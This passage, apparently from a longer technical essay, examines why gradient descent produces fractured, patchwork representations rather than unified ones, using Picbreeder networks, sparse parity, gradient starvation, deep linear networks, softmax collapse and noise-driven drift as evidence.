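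The evolved network represents the parts of the apple picture separately. Different units handle the background, the body and the stem, and changing a single weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. The trained network mixes these parts. Changing one of its weights alters both the size of the apple and the stem, and changing another alters the colour of both the stem and the background.

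CPPNs use an unusual mixture of functions, so Kumar and colleagues also trained standard networks made only of rectifiers on all three images. These networks were disorderly too. In the skull version, many units showed a skull overlaid with erratic ripples, which cancelled out before the output. Cancellation makes a network fragile. If an output of 1 comes from 5 − 4, raising the first term by 10% raises the output by 50%. These results show that the disorder doesn't depend on the unusual functions. They don't show that an orderly rectifier network could draw the same images, because there were no evolved rectifier networks for comparison.

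Another possibility is that the trained network has an orderly representation that we miss by looking at one unit at a time. Suppose one unit's pattern is S + A and another's is S − A, where S is symmetric and A is not. Neither pattern looks symmetric, but adding them gives 2S. A later layer can do this addition, so the symmetric pattern is available to the network even though no single unit shows it.

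Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they combined the units of each layer into new patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that account for most of the variation. The trained skull network then looked slightly better organised, but still far less so than the evolved one. Because there are infinitely many other ways to combine the units, they also chose one unit at random and changed all its outgoing weights together, in random proportions. The evolved picture still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one became distorted.

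The second check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding the right combination. Most patterns in the evolved network are already symmetric, so feeding more of one into the next layer usually adds something symmetric. If the trained network were the evolved one with its patterns mixed by a rotation, random changes should have been equally harmless to it.

### Symmetry first, skull later

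Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which features appeared during the two searches. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, when the picture looked nothing like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came later, and the skull after that. The butterfly's ancestors also became symmetric early. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture without first producing a symmetric one.

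In a CPPN, an early discovery can last because later features build on it. Once a network uses a bell-curve unit to draw a symmetric blob, a later mutation that uses that unit to add an eye will add one on each side. Other features built on that unit will also be symmetric unless another connection distinguishes left from right.

With a fixed target, gradient descent starts correcting errors on both sides at once. If the network hasn't found the symmetry first, it learns the two sides separately and would have to merge them later. Kumar and colleagues expect merging them to be hard, "if possible at all".

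This account is plausible, but the two searches differed in more than order. NEAT started with small networks that had little room for a patchwork, and people chose which images survived. To isolate the effect of order, someone could train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in turn, then on the skull itself. Kumar and colleagues discuss training curricula in general terms but did not try this.

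An older experiment separates some of these factors. In *On the deleterious effects of a priori objectives on evolution and representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley kept NEAT but replaced the human users with fixed targets, which were images from Picbreeder. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the original networks for the same images. So starting with a small network and growing it doesn't guarantee a compact result, and gradient descent is not the only method that produces bloat.

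But the experiment both removed the users and added a target, so we can't tell which change mattered. Bloat is also weaker evidence than a failed causal test, because the extra units might be harmless copies. Kumar and colleagues describe bloat only as a hint of a fractured representation.

More recent work suggests that a Picbreeder-like history may not be necessary. Sheppard and colleagues trained the butterfly network by gradient descent, with a fixed target and the network at full size from the start. They added a penalty on activity patterns that a small second network could not compress, and some runs produced noticeably more symmetric hidden patterns. The results varied with the random seed, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. The researchers think the penalty works by steering training along a different path, so the order of learning could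 still matter.

The outcome may also depend on the network's connections and depth. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied when gradient descent finds compositional solutions, which build an output from reusable parts. They found such solutions only in some sparse networks, and it mattered more which connections remained than how many. The best depth varied with the target, and networks shallower or deeper than that ended up with fractured solutions. The researchers also propose a pruning method for finding suitable connections and a rule of thumb for choosing the depth.

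By this account, Kumar and colleagues may have made a unified solution harder to reach by connecting each unit to every unit in the next layer. But the right connections were evidently not enough for the skull. Its original wiring was sparse and could support a unified solution, yet gradient descent failed three times to find one.

### Objections to the comparison

Three images are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues chose them from among Picbreeder's notable successes. They cite a broader study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2018), which found that Picbreeder networks commonly represented meaningful features separately. As for the networks trained by gradient descent, Sheppard and colleagues retrained the butterfly network without regularisation, using a popular variant called Adam, and got the same kind of irregular patterns. The disorder is unlikely to be an accident of one training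 run, but we know less about how it varies across pictures.

The main findings also rest on visual judgement. The difference is easy to see in the published images, but intermediate cases are hard to rank and results are hard to compare across studies without a number. Kevin Xu worked on this problem in an undergraduate thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *Measuring and mitigating fractured entangled representations in neural networks* (2026). Sheppard and colleagues report that he applied total variation, a measure from image analysis, to the networks' activity patterns.

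Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 2, while the rippled row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 5. It works for measuring the ripples in the trained networks, but it doesn't detect symmetry. The lopsided row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1, less than the symmetric first row. To measure symmetry, we'd have to compare each pattern with its mirror image.

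The bell curve makes symmetry easy for a CPPN to produce, but this can't explain the difference between the two skull networks, because both had the same functions available. Both also received d, which is already the same on the left and the right. Together, y and d determine |x|, so a network could draw any perfectly symmetric picture without using x. The skull is slightly asymmetric and needs x for some details, but most of it could have been drawn this way. The bell curve does make it less surprising that symmetry appeared early in Picbreeder.

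Human selection is a more serious problem for the comparison. People like symmetric pictures, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, so Picbreeder's visitors favoured regularity in a way that the squared loss did not. They also chose among mutated offspring. If changing any weight ruined a network's picture, most of its offspring would have looked bad, and visitors would probably have abandoned it. Evolution had therefore selected the skull's ancestors for something close to what the single-weight test measures, while gradient descent was scored only on the picture.

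This makes the experiment a poor comparison of evolution and gradient descent, but Kumar and colleagues use Picbreeder to show that a much more orderly network exists, not to compare the two methods. The human selection doesn't weaken that result, although it makes it harder to say which feature of Picbreeder's search was responsible.

Training did not favor an orderly solution, because it covered every pixel and left no missing regions where knowledge of the left side could have helped with the right. The disadvantage of a patchwork should appear when a network has to learn something further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compares Picbreeder networks with fractured ones on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on a new task. Sheppard and colleagues cite it as evidence that the evolved networks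 are well suited to continual learning.

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as a stand-in for a large language model, comparing the colours at every position in the picture to the model's answers to every possible input. But a language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Its training data also contain the same regularity in many different contexts, whereas a network trained on one skull gets a single example of a symmetric face.

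For future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, using an extra input to select which skull to draw. At some point, representing the symmetry once might become more efficient, or the network might accumulate more patches.

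## Why training reaches local solutions first

Freeborn's second premise, discoverability, is that gradient descent finds patchworks before unified solutions. His evidence is that networks often learn shortcuts, but this doesn't directly test which kind of solution comes first. Among calculations and experiments by other researchers, some support the premise and others contradict it. The order depends on how much each part of a shared computation helps before the other parts are in place, and on how many examples that part helps with.

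### How one piece outgrows another

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small change would reduce the present error. The step does not depend on what the parameter might contribute later, once other parts have formed. A weight that reduces the error by itself therefore starts growing at once. If three weights help only when multiplied together, each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, which is tiny while all three are small.

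Suppose the right output is 1 for every input, and the data fall into two equal halves. The network outputs u + pqr, where u is a patch, a separate weight for each half, and p, q and r are weights shared by both halves. All the weights start at 0.1, so the residual is about 0.9. If the loss is half the average squared residual, each patch starts growing at a rate of 0.45, because it affects half the examples. The shared weight p starts growing at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, fifty times slower. The patches soon remove the error, and all the weights stop growing. By then, the patches supply 99.8% of the output and the shared term pqr supplies 0.2%.

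If the same data is instead divided into 100 groups, each with its own patch, a patch affects only 1% of the examples, so its growth rate starts at 0.009, the same as p's. The patches' growth then slows as the residual shrinks, while p's growth speeds up because q and r are growing too. By the end of training, the shared term supplies 81% of the output. If all the weights start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the patches supply about 98% again.

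A shared computation is at a disadvantage because its parts depend on each other, but more examples contribute to its gradient. Freeborn's premise includes only the disadvantage.

### Sparse parity

The disadvantage is especially large in the sparse parity problem. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to identify which k bits matter, and with n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, a network that has found the first two bits and outputs x₁x₂ is right exactly half the time, because x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It does no better than a network that outputs the product of two irrelevant bits.

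Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks can still learn small versions of the problem. They tested fifteen network designs on strings of up to 30 bits, with up to four relevant bits. For most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

To explain the delay, they analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each of which contains one relevant bit. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as it was for p, q and r. Their analysis uses a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink as the output approaches the label. With k = 3 and equal weights w, each weight then grows at a rate of w², so it takes 1/a − 1/b units of time to grow from a to b, or 9 units to grow from 0.1 to 1. After 8 units, w is 0.5 and the product of the three weights is an eighth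 of its final value.

The weights grow throughout this period even though the accuracy hardly changes. Barak and colleagues also ruled out that training finds the right bits by luck. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did.

These networks received new random examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. When Barak and colleagues instead reused a fixed training set of moderate size, with weight decay, the networks first memorised the examples and learned the parity much later. Freeborn predicts this order, but here it depended on the training set being small enough to memorise.

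### Gradient starvation

In the model with two patches, the shared term stopped growing because the patches had removed the error that was driving its growth. In classification, this effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and showed that features present in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the analysis to features of different strengths.

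Consider a classifier that chooses between the labels y = +1 and y = −1. Its input contains a strong feature, equal to 3y, and a weak feature, equal to y, so either one is enough to identify the label. Let w₁ be the weight on the strong feature and w₂ the weight on the weak one. The margin, which is the logit multiplied by the right label, is

m = 3w₁ + w₂.

The classifier gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the residual is r = 1/(1 + e^m). Under gradient descent, w₁ grows at a rate of 3r and w₂ at a rate of r.

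Both weights start at zero, where r = 0.5. The strong feature's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so this feature always supplies 90% of the margin. The margin reaches 5 after about 15 units of time, when w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. By then the residual has fallen to 0.007, so w₂ does not double to 1.0 until about t = 2,200.

Without the strong feature, w₂ would have reached 2.6 after the same 15 units. When a new example lacks the strong feature, the classifier trained on both features gives the right answer a probability of 62%, while the one trained on the weak feature alone gives it 93%. If the strong feature points the wrong way, the first classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 98%.

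Pezeshki and colleagues proved more generally that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network whose internal features barely change during training.

Starvation reinforces whatever the network learns first, so it can't explain why a patchwork would come first. If a shared computation removes the error early, little gradient is left to train the patches. Starvation is also incomplete when some training examples lack the strong feature, because the error on those examples stays large and continues to train the weak feature.

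### Shortcuts in coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the effect on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label on 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images.

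The network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. When trained on greyscale versions, it reached 73.0% on the test images, so it could learn the shapes.

This is a clear case of a shortcut, but it is weak evidence for the role of discoverability. Colour predicted the training labels more accurately than shape did, so even a learner that found both equally easy would have followed colour when they disagreed. Colour and shape together could not have produced 91.1% accuracy, so the network must also have memorised some of the wrong labels. Nor is this an example of a patchwork, since the network relied on one colour detector for every image.

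Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large logits, which leaves some residual after the network has learned the colours. Accuracy on the test images rose to 68.4%. But they chose the penalty's settings using the test environment, which is possible only if someone already knows about the shortcut.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied the difficulty and accuracy of cues separately. Each cue was the parity of a bit string, so Paren could make it harder by using more bits and less accurate by adding random errors. Five easy cues were right 60% of the time, and one harder cue was always right. A feedforward network and a transformer both fitted about 99.9% of 8,000 training examples, but they struggled to use the harder cue when it had ten or more bits. When the easy cues had only two bits each, this threshold rose to fourteen bits.

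Together, the five easy cues can be right only about 68% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The networks must therefore have memorised many of the remaining examples, although one exact rule covered them all. This is much closer to a patchwork than the colour shortcut is. Both networks could learn a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples when it was the only cue, even with a tenth of the training time. But the easy cues added irrelevant bits that the networks had to search through to find the exact cue, so starvation may not be the only cause.

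### The lazy regime

A network can also fit its data while hardly learning any new features. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and large initial weights can produce it. Suppose a network has two weights, w and v, and outputs their product minus its initial value, so the output starts at 0. The target is 1. If both weights start at 10, their product must rise from 100 to 101, and each weight grows by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, the product must rise from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight grows about tenfold.

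Very wide networks can behave the same way, because tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. The hidden units respond almost as they did before training, so the network acts like a linear model on a fixed set of random features. Training on one input then affects the output at another only to the extent that the same features respond to both. In the |x| example, if every hidden unit responds on only one side of zero and stays that way, training on x = 3 does not change the output at x = −3.

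Barak and colleagues proved that no fixed set of features can fit every sparse parity unless the set, or the weights on it, is very large. Their small networks learned parities, so the networks must have left the lazy regime. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), parities have become a standard way to show the difference between learning features and combining fixed ones.

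### Broad distinctions first

Deep linear networks provide the best evidence against discoverability. These networks have several layers but no rectifiers, so the output is the input multiplied by each layer's weight matrix in turn. Their learning is still nonlinear, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' weights.

Learning in such a network can separate into independent modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The strength of a mode in the data is its singular value, s. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, give equations that also cover more complicated networks. For two layers with small, equal starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the equations reduce to

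τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where a is how much of the mode the network has learned and τ sets the time scale. Solving for the time it takes to get from a₀ to a₁ gives

t = (τ/2s) ln[a₁(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a₁))].

Strong modes therefore take less time. Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a robin, an oak and a pine. All four grow, both birds fly, both trees have bark, and each item has one property of its own. With one input unit per item, errors summed over the items and a₀ = 0.001, the modes reach half their full strength at these times:

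| What the mode captures | Singular value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What the four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Birds versus trees | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Differences within each pair | 1.00 | 3.5τ |

The network learns what the items share before it learns what sets each one apart, because more examples contribute to the broader modes.

Saxe and colleagues also showed this advantage in a network with seven groups of input units and seven groups of output units. The network had to apply the same mapping for every pairing of an input group with an output group, and they trained it on 28 of the 49 pairings. The middle weights were used in all 28, whereas each set of input or output weights was used in only four, so the middle weights learned faster. The trained network was also correct on the 21 pairings that were left out of training.

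However, Saxe and colleagues specified which input and output pathways were active for each example and left the middle one always on, so the network didn't have to learn that all the inputs could go through the same weights. Without that help, separate pathways can form. When they trained an ordinary rectifier network on XOR, the parity of two bits, they found four types of hidden unit, and a model with a separate pathway for each of the four examples closely matched the network's learning curve. Two rectifiers and a constant would have been enough, since x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1. With only four examples, though, there is little difference between a general rule and a lookup table.

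Rectifier networks can also learn what the parts of a target have in common first. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target made by adding two rectifiers that point in different directions. From the start, the signal is stronger along the direction halfway between them than along the direction that separates them, so the network learns the separation later. This order doesn't guarantee a unified result, because a network might learn the average correctly and then fit the remaining details with separate patches.

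### Simple functions and short programs

Mingard and colleagues (2025) make a more general case against discoverability. In Paren's summary, they claim that neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor that favours functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which short programs can compute. A related argument is that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them. One rule is usually shorter to write down than many patches, so this bias would often favour unified solutions.

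A short program can be hard to find by gradient descent. For example, a program that computes a sparse parity by multiplying three of fifty bits is very short, but Barak and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised network is exponentially unlikely to be noticeably correlated with a sparse parity. Simplicity is therefore different from what Paren, following earlier work, calls availability, which is how easily a network can learn to use a feature.

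Even so, networks sometimes learn a parity when they could memorise the examples instead. In Paren's experiments, both types of network learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs. The feedforward network did so without regularisation from weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

With 18 bits, the transformer's solution depended on the amount of data. After 10,000 steps on 2,400 examples, its accuracy was 99.3% on the training set and 53.7% on the test set, so it had mostly memorised. After 100,000 steps on 80,000 examples, both were 100%. If every training example is new, training and test accuracy have to rise together, because both measure performance on unseen inputs.

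More data can also leave the network with no solution. With 80,000 examples but only 10,000 steps, the same transformer reached only 50.6% accuracy on its training set. With new examples at every step, it failed to learn parities of 12 bits or more in the same number of steps. Paren found that a larger variety of examples slowed the transformer's learning even when each example appeared equally often.

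### When the easy solution is the unified one

Gradient descent finds a unified solution easily when improving any part of the shared computation immediately helps with many examples. Saxe's network met this condition because its inputs already passed through the same weights. A patchwork is easier to find when the shared computation doesn't work until several parts are in place and a manageable number of patches can remove the error sooner.

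In the |x| example, a network can learn one shared curve or fit the two sides separately. Once it folds the input, errors on both sides train the same units, so the shared curve is fitted to twice as many examples. Without the fold, the network may fit both sides before training creates any pressure to connect them. Kumar and colleagues' account of the skull, in which symmetry came first only in the evolved network, is consistent with this pattern.

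Freeborn's premise is therefore too broad to apply to gradient descent in general. It is more plausible for computations like modular addition. There, the number codes, the multiplication and the final comparison all have to match, but a network can memorise a training pair without any of them.

### Recovering Boolean circuits

Replacing gradient descent with a different search also tests the premise. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) generated data from two random five-layer logic circuits, each with 32 input and 32 output bits. Each node either copied a bit or combined several, using AND and OR gates in one circuit and gates that output the majority of three bits in the other. Elser and Lal estimated that 176 examples contained enough information to identify the AND/OR circuit and that 132 were enough for the majority circuit.

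Standard rectifier networks trained on 256 examples from the majority circuit fitted every training bit but got only about 74% of the output bits right on new inputs. They got all 32 bits right less than 0.25% of the time. The training used AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that includes weight decay.

The alternative method gives each training example its own copy of the network, including the weights, and repeatedly combines two corrections instead of minimising a loss. One makes every unit in every copy consistent with its own inputs and weights. The other makes connected units agree and brings the weights of all the copies together. A solution has to satisfy both. With more than 256 examples, this method's accuracy on new inputs approached 100% for both circuits.

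The search method may not have been the only cause of the difference, because Elser and Lal restricted the units in the constraint-based network to simple gates like those in the original circuits, whereas the standard network could use any weights. They tried several ways of making the gradient-trained networks more like the constraint-based one. Restricting hidden units to two output values worked best, but accuracy on new inputs reached only 84.8% with 512 examples, and none of these versions had exactly the same restrictions as the constraint-based network. The experiment shows that compact solutions existed and that standard training did not find them within a million steps, but not how much of the gap was due to gradient descent itself.

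Gradient descent did better on Rule 30, a simpler task in which each of 16 cells gets a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. With a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, the network reached about 99% accuracy on new inputs after training on 96 examples, and 100% after training on 160. It fitted the training examples first, then learned the rule abruptly after a much longer period in which the penalty fell. It had to implement the rule separately for each cell because the architecture didn't share weights between positions. When Elser and Lal trained the network to compute two steps of the rule at once, so that each output depended on five cells, the same method struggled to fit even the training data.

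## Why low error leaves little pressure to reorganise

According to Freeborn's third premise, stability, if training reaches a patchwork first, the loss then puts little or no pressure on the network to reorganise, because the patchwork already gives the right answers. With one common loss function, the pressure disappears completely once the error is zero, but with another, a small pressure remains that can matter over a long training run.

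### When the residual reaches zero

With a squared loss, the gradient for any weight is proportional to an average, over the training examples, of

residual × sensitivity.

An example's sensitivity to a weight is how much the model's output for that example changes when the weight moves slightly. If every residual is zero, the gradient is zero whatever the sensitivities are, so gradient descent stops at any point where the loss is zero.

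Suppose a network's output is αA + (1 − α)B, a blend of a unified circuit A and a patchwork B. The derivative of the output with respect to α is A − B. Both circuits fit the training data, so this difference, like the residual, is zero on every training example. Even if new targets made the residuals large again, the loss would at first have no slope along α.

The pressure to reorganise fades before the residual reaches zero. In the previous section's example with two patches and a shared term pqr, the residual falls exponentially. By the time the residual reaches 0.01, p has grown from 0.1 to about 0.12 and will grow by only another 0.0003 however long training continues.

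A network can reach perfect accuracy on its training data while still far from the zero-loss set. Suppose it should output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, but it outputs 0.4 for the right answer and 0.1 for each of the others. It already chooses correctly, but its residuals are large and still drive learning.

### Why cross-entropy is different

Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. As in the two-feature classifier, the residual depends on the margin m, here the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the other logits. When m is large, the residual is close to e^(−m), which never reaches zero.

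If the margin m grows at a rate equal to the residual, then after a while m is roughly ln t, where t is the training time. Reaching a margin of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching a margin of 10. The margin still keeps growing, because the residual shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over time has no limit, whereas an exponentially falling residual adds up to a fixed amount.

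This can change the outcome. Suppose the same two patches and shared term again start at 0.1, but u + pqr is now a logit trained with cross-entropy. The margin reaches 5 at about t = 210, when the patches supply 90% of it. The three shared weights keep growing, and by about t = 1,100 the shared term supplies half of a margin of 9.6. With a squared loss, the shared term would have stayed at 0.2% of the output.

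The example makes the shared computation easier to learn than it would usually be, because only three weights need to grow and all of them already have the right sign. A network that has memorised sums has no partly formed circuit for addition that training could strengthen, or at best a weak one.

More generally, Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent on homogeneous networks can go on increasing the margin relative to the size of the weights even after training accuracy is perfect, as Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) recount in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies all the logits by some power of that constant. A shared computation may have an advantage in increasing this relative margin, because the same weights raise the margin on many examples.

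### Scaling up the logits

A network can also lower its cross-entropy without learning anything. Suppose a network with three layers of weights and no biases gives the right answer a logit of 5 and the only other answer a logit of 0. Increasing every weight by 10% multiplies both logits by 1.1³ = 1.331, which raises the right answer's logit to 6.66. The loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.0013, but the network still gives the same answer to every input.

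Prieto and colleagues call this *naïve loss minimization*, a change to the parameters that lowers the training loss while multiplying all the logits, for every input, by the same constant greater than 1. In the blend of two circuits, such a change scales up both circuits' contributions to the logits equally and leaves α unchanged.

They measured how much of training goes into scaling. Once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates turned towards the scaling direction, and in the output layers their cosine similarity with it reached 0.9. A value of 1 would mean that the update only scaled, and 0 that it did no scaling. Even at 0.9, the part of the update at right angles to the scaling direction is almost half as long as the part along it, so some useful learning could still take place as long as the updates continue.

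### When rounding removes the signal

They may not continue, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, gives the right answer y the probability

e^(z_y) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where the z's are the logits. In float32, a standard number format, each number has 24 significant binary digits. Adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1.

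*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is right. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all three to avoid huge numbers, so the exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015. Their sum should be 1.00000003, but float32 rounds it to 1. The right answer's probability is then exactly 1, and the loss and the right answer's residual are exactly 0.

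Prieto and colleagues named this *softmax collapse*. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in float32, 36.7 in the more precise float64, and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

Collapse removes only the right answer's part of the gradient. The software computes the wrong answers' probabilities without adding them to 1, so these stay slightly above zero and keep pushing the wrong logits down. To test whether losing the right answer's part is enough to stop learning, Prieto and colleagues removed it from epoch 6,000 onward in a network that was partway through generalising, and the network stopped improving.

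In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs (about 5,100 sums) and no weight decay. The network fitted these sums, but its accuracy on the others stayed at chance. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stalled when softmax collapse set in. Switching the softmax to float64 postponed the stall. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, and even float64 did not delay it long enough.

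### Two ways of keeping the signal

Prieto and colleagues then removed the problem in two different ways. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential e^x in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

- x + 1 if x is zero or positive
- 1/(1 − x) if x is negative.

With StableMax and no weight decay, the network generalised from the same 40% of pairs. Its parameter norm rose substantially as it did, so grokking doesn't require a shrinking norm. The output weights also came to depend on only a few frequencies, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial, and they did not trace the whole circuit or intervene on it.

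The second method removes the scaling itself. At each step it subtracts the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. With small steps, the parameter norm then hardly changes, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of its weight vector. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorisation first.

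The success of StableMax doesn't prove that rounding was the only obstacle, because StableMax also produces a larger residual, which would keep the network learning for longer even on a computer with unlimited precision. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, StableMax gives values of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the right answer has a probability of 98%. The residual is about 0.02, over 600,000 times what the ordinary softmax would give without rounding.

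Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They rewrote cross-entropy to compute the right answer's gradient without first adding the tiny term to 1, which removes the rounding error but leaves the loss function mathematically unchanged. They then trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard version, test accuracy rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margin reached the float32 threshold around step 1,250. With the corrected version, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

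The sudden drop came from Adam, the variant of gradient descent used in training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the steps can stay large while the gradients shrink. After softmax collapse, the gradients almost vanish and the running average decays. If an example's margin then slips back below the threshold, its gradient suddenly returns, and Adam divides it by the now very small average, which produces a huge step. Researchers had already observed these jumps and called them slingshots.

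Adam also makes margins grow faster. The logarithmic rate above holds for plain gradient descent, where steps shrink with the gradients. Adam keeps its steps nearly full size until the gradients become comparable to a small constant in the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸. For a typical network that happens at a margin of about 18, just past the float32 threshold. So a network trained with Adam's usual settings can run into softmax collapse quite soon after fitting its data.

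With a squared loss, a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, because logits that are too large overshoot their targets and raise the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers saw shallow networks grok with a squared loss and no regularisation. But in the same settings, their own networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise.

### Drift caused by noise

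Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the targets may contain errors. Either source of noise can make individual steps non-zero even where the average gradient is zero. Some effects of this noise accumulate instead of cancelling out.

Take the network with two weights and output wvx, with x = 1. Suppose the target is 1.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The best fit is wv = 1, and every point on that curve has the same average loss. At each step, with learning rate η and residual r, w changes by −ηrv and v changes by −ηrw. If we work out the new value of w² − v², the terms in ηr cancel and we get

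new (w² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (w² − v²).

The difference between the two squared weights shrinks at every step, whether the residual is positive or negative. The network therefore drifts along the curve towards w = v, although all points on the curve fit the data equally well. With a learning rate of 0.1 and residuals of about 0.1, the difference halves in roughly 7,000 steps. This takes roughly 700,000 steps if the residuals are only 0.01, and the difference stays the same if they are zero.

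Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, study this force in general. To a first approximation, taking noisy steps of size η is like following the smooth gradient of a modified loss, equal to the original loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the noisy gradient. Where the original loss is flat, the second term determines which way the network moves. When the researchers trained an image classifier and lowered the learning rate after 100 epochs, the gradients became larger, as we would expect if the second term had been keeping them small at the higher rate.

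A small extension of the example to patchworks suggests that noise need not push training towards shared weights rather than separate ones. In this version, the inputs fall into ten groups. One pair of weights, with product pq, serves all ten, and each group also has its own pair, with product uv. The output for every group is pq + uv = 1, so if the shared pair contributes a, each separate pair contributes 1 − a.

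Noise first equalises the two weights within each pair, so p² = q² = a and u² = v² = 1 − a. For any one example, the squared sensitivities add up to 2a + 2(1 − a) = 2. This total is the same for every a, so noise doesn't push the solution towards either ten patches or one shared product. If the shared product had three weights instead of two, the total would be 3 for the purely shared solution and 2 for the pure patchwork, and noise would push the solution towards relying mostly on the patches.

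Weight decay would penalise the two solutions differently because it applies to every weight in the network, including those in the nine patches that a given example doesn't use.

### A proof that noise can select a representation

In a more elaborate model, noise picks out a single kind of representation from infinitely many. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) compares two deep linear networks, each with a fixed matrix before its trainable layers and another after them. The networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each receives the input data transformed by a different invertible matrix. The targets are a linear function of the original input plus random noise.

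By one definition, two hidden layers match if the inner product between the representations of any two inputs is the same in both layers, up to a single constant factor. The representations then differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Most solutions don't match. Stretching one coordinate of a hidden layer and shrinking its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, as with rectifiers, but changes the inner products. Replacing the stretch with any invertible matrix, and the shrinking with its inverse, also gives a solution, so the minima of the ordinary loss include infinitely many hidden representations.

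The proof shows that the minima favoured by noise all match. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Stretching one layer and shrinking the next leaves the loss alone but changes the size of the noisy gradients. One layer's gradient grows while the other's shrinks, and a single balance between them makes the total smallest. In the two-weight network, this balance was w² = v².
2. At that balance, the pattern of correlations in a hidden layer must be proportional to the pattern of correlations in the gradient that reaches it.
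3. At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the only residual left is the noise in the targets. This is independent of the input, so the average gradient splits into a part that depends on the inputs and a part that depends on the noise.
4. Together with the requirement that all the layers multiply out to the right function, this fixes the hidden representation up to rotation and scale. The depth, the width, the fixed matrices and the form of the input all drop out.

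The result describes the minima of the modified loss in the limit of a small learning rate. Ziyin and Chuang don't prove that training reaches these minima, but they suggest this as a possible next step. In experiments by Ziyin and colleagues, however, two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of digits came to match in every pair of layers, both when the networks were linear and when they used a nonlinear unit.

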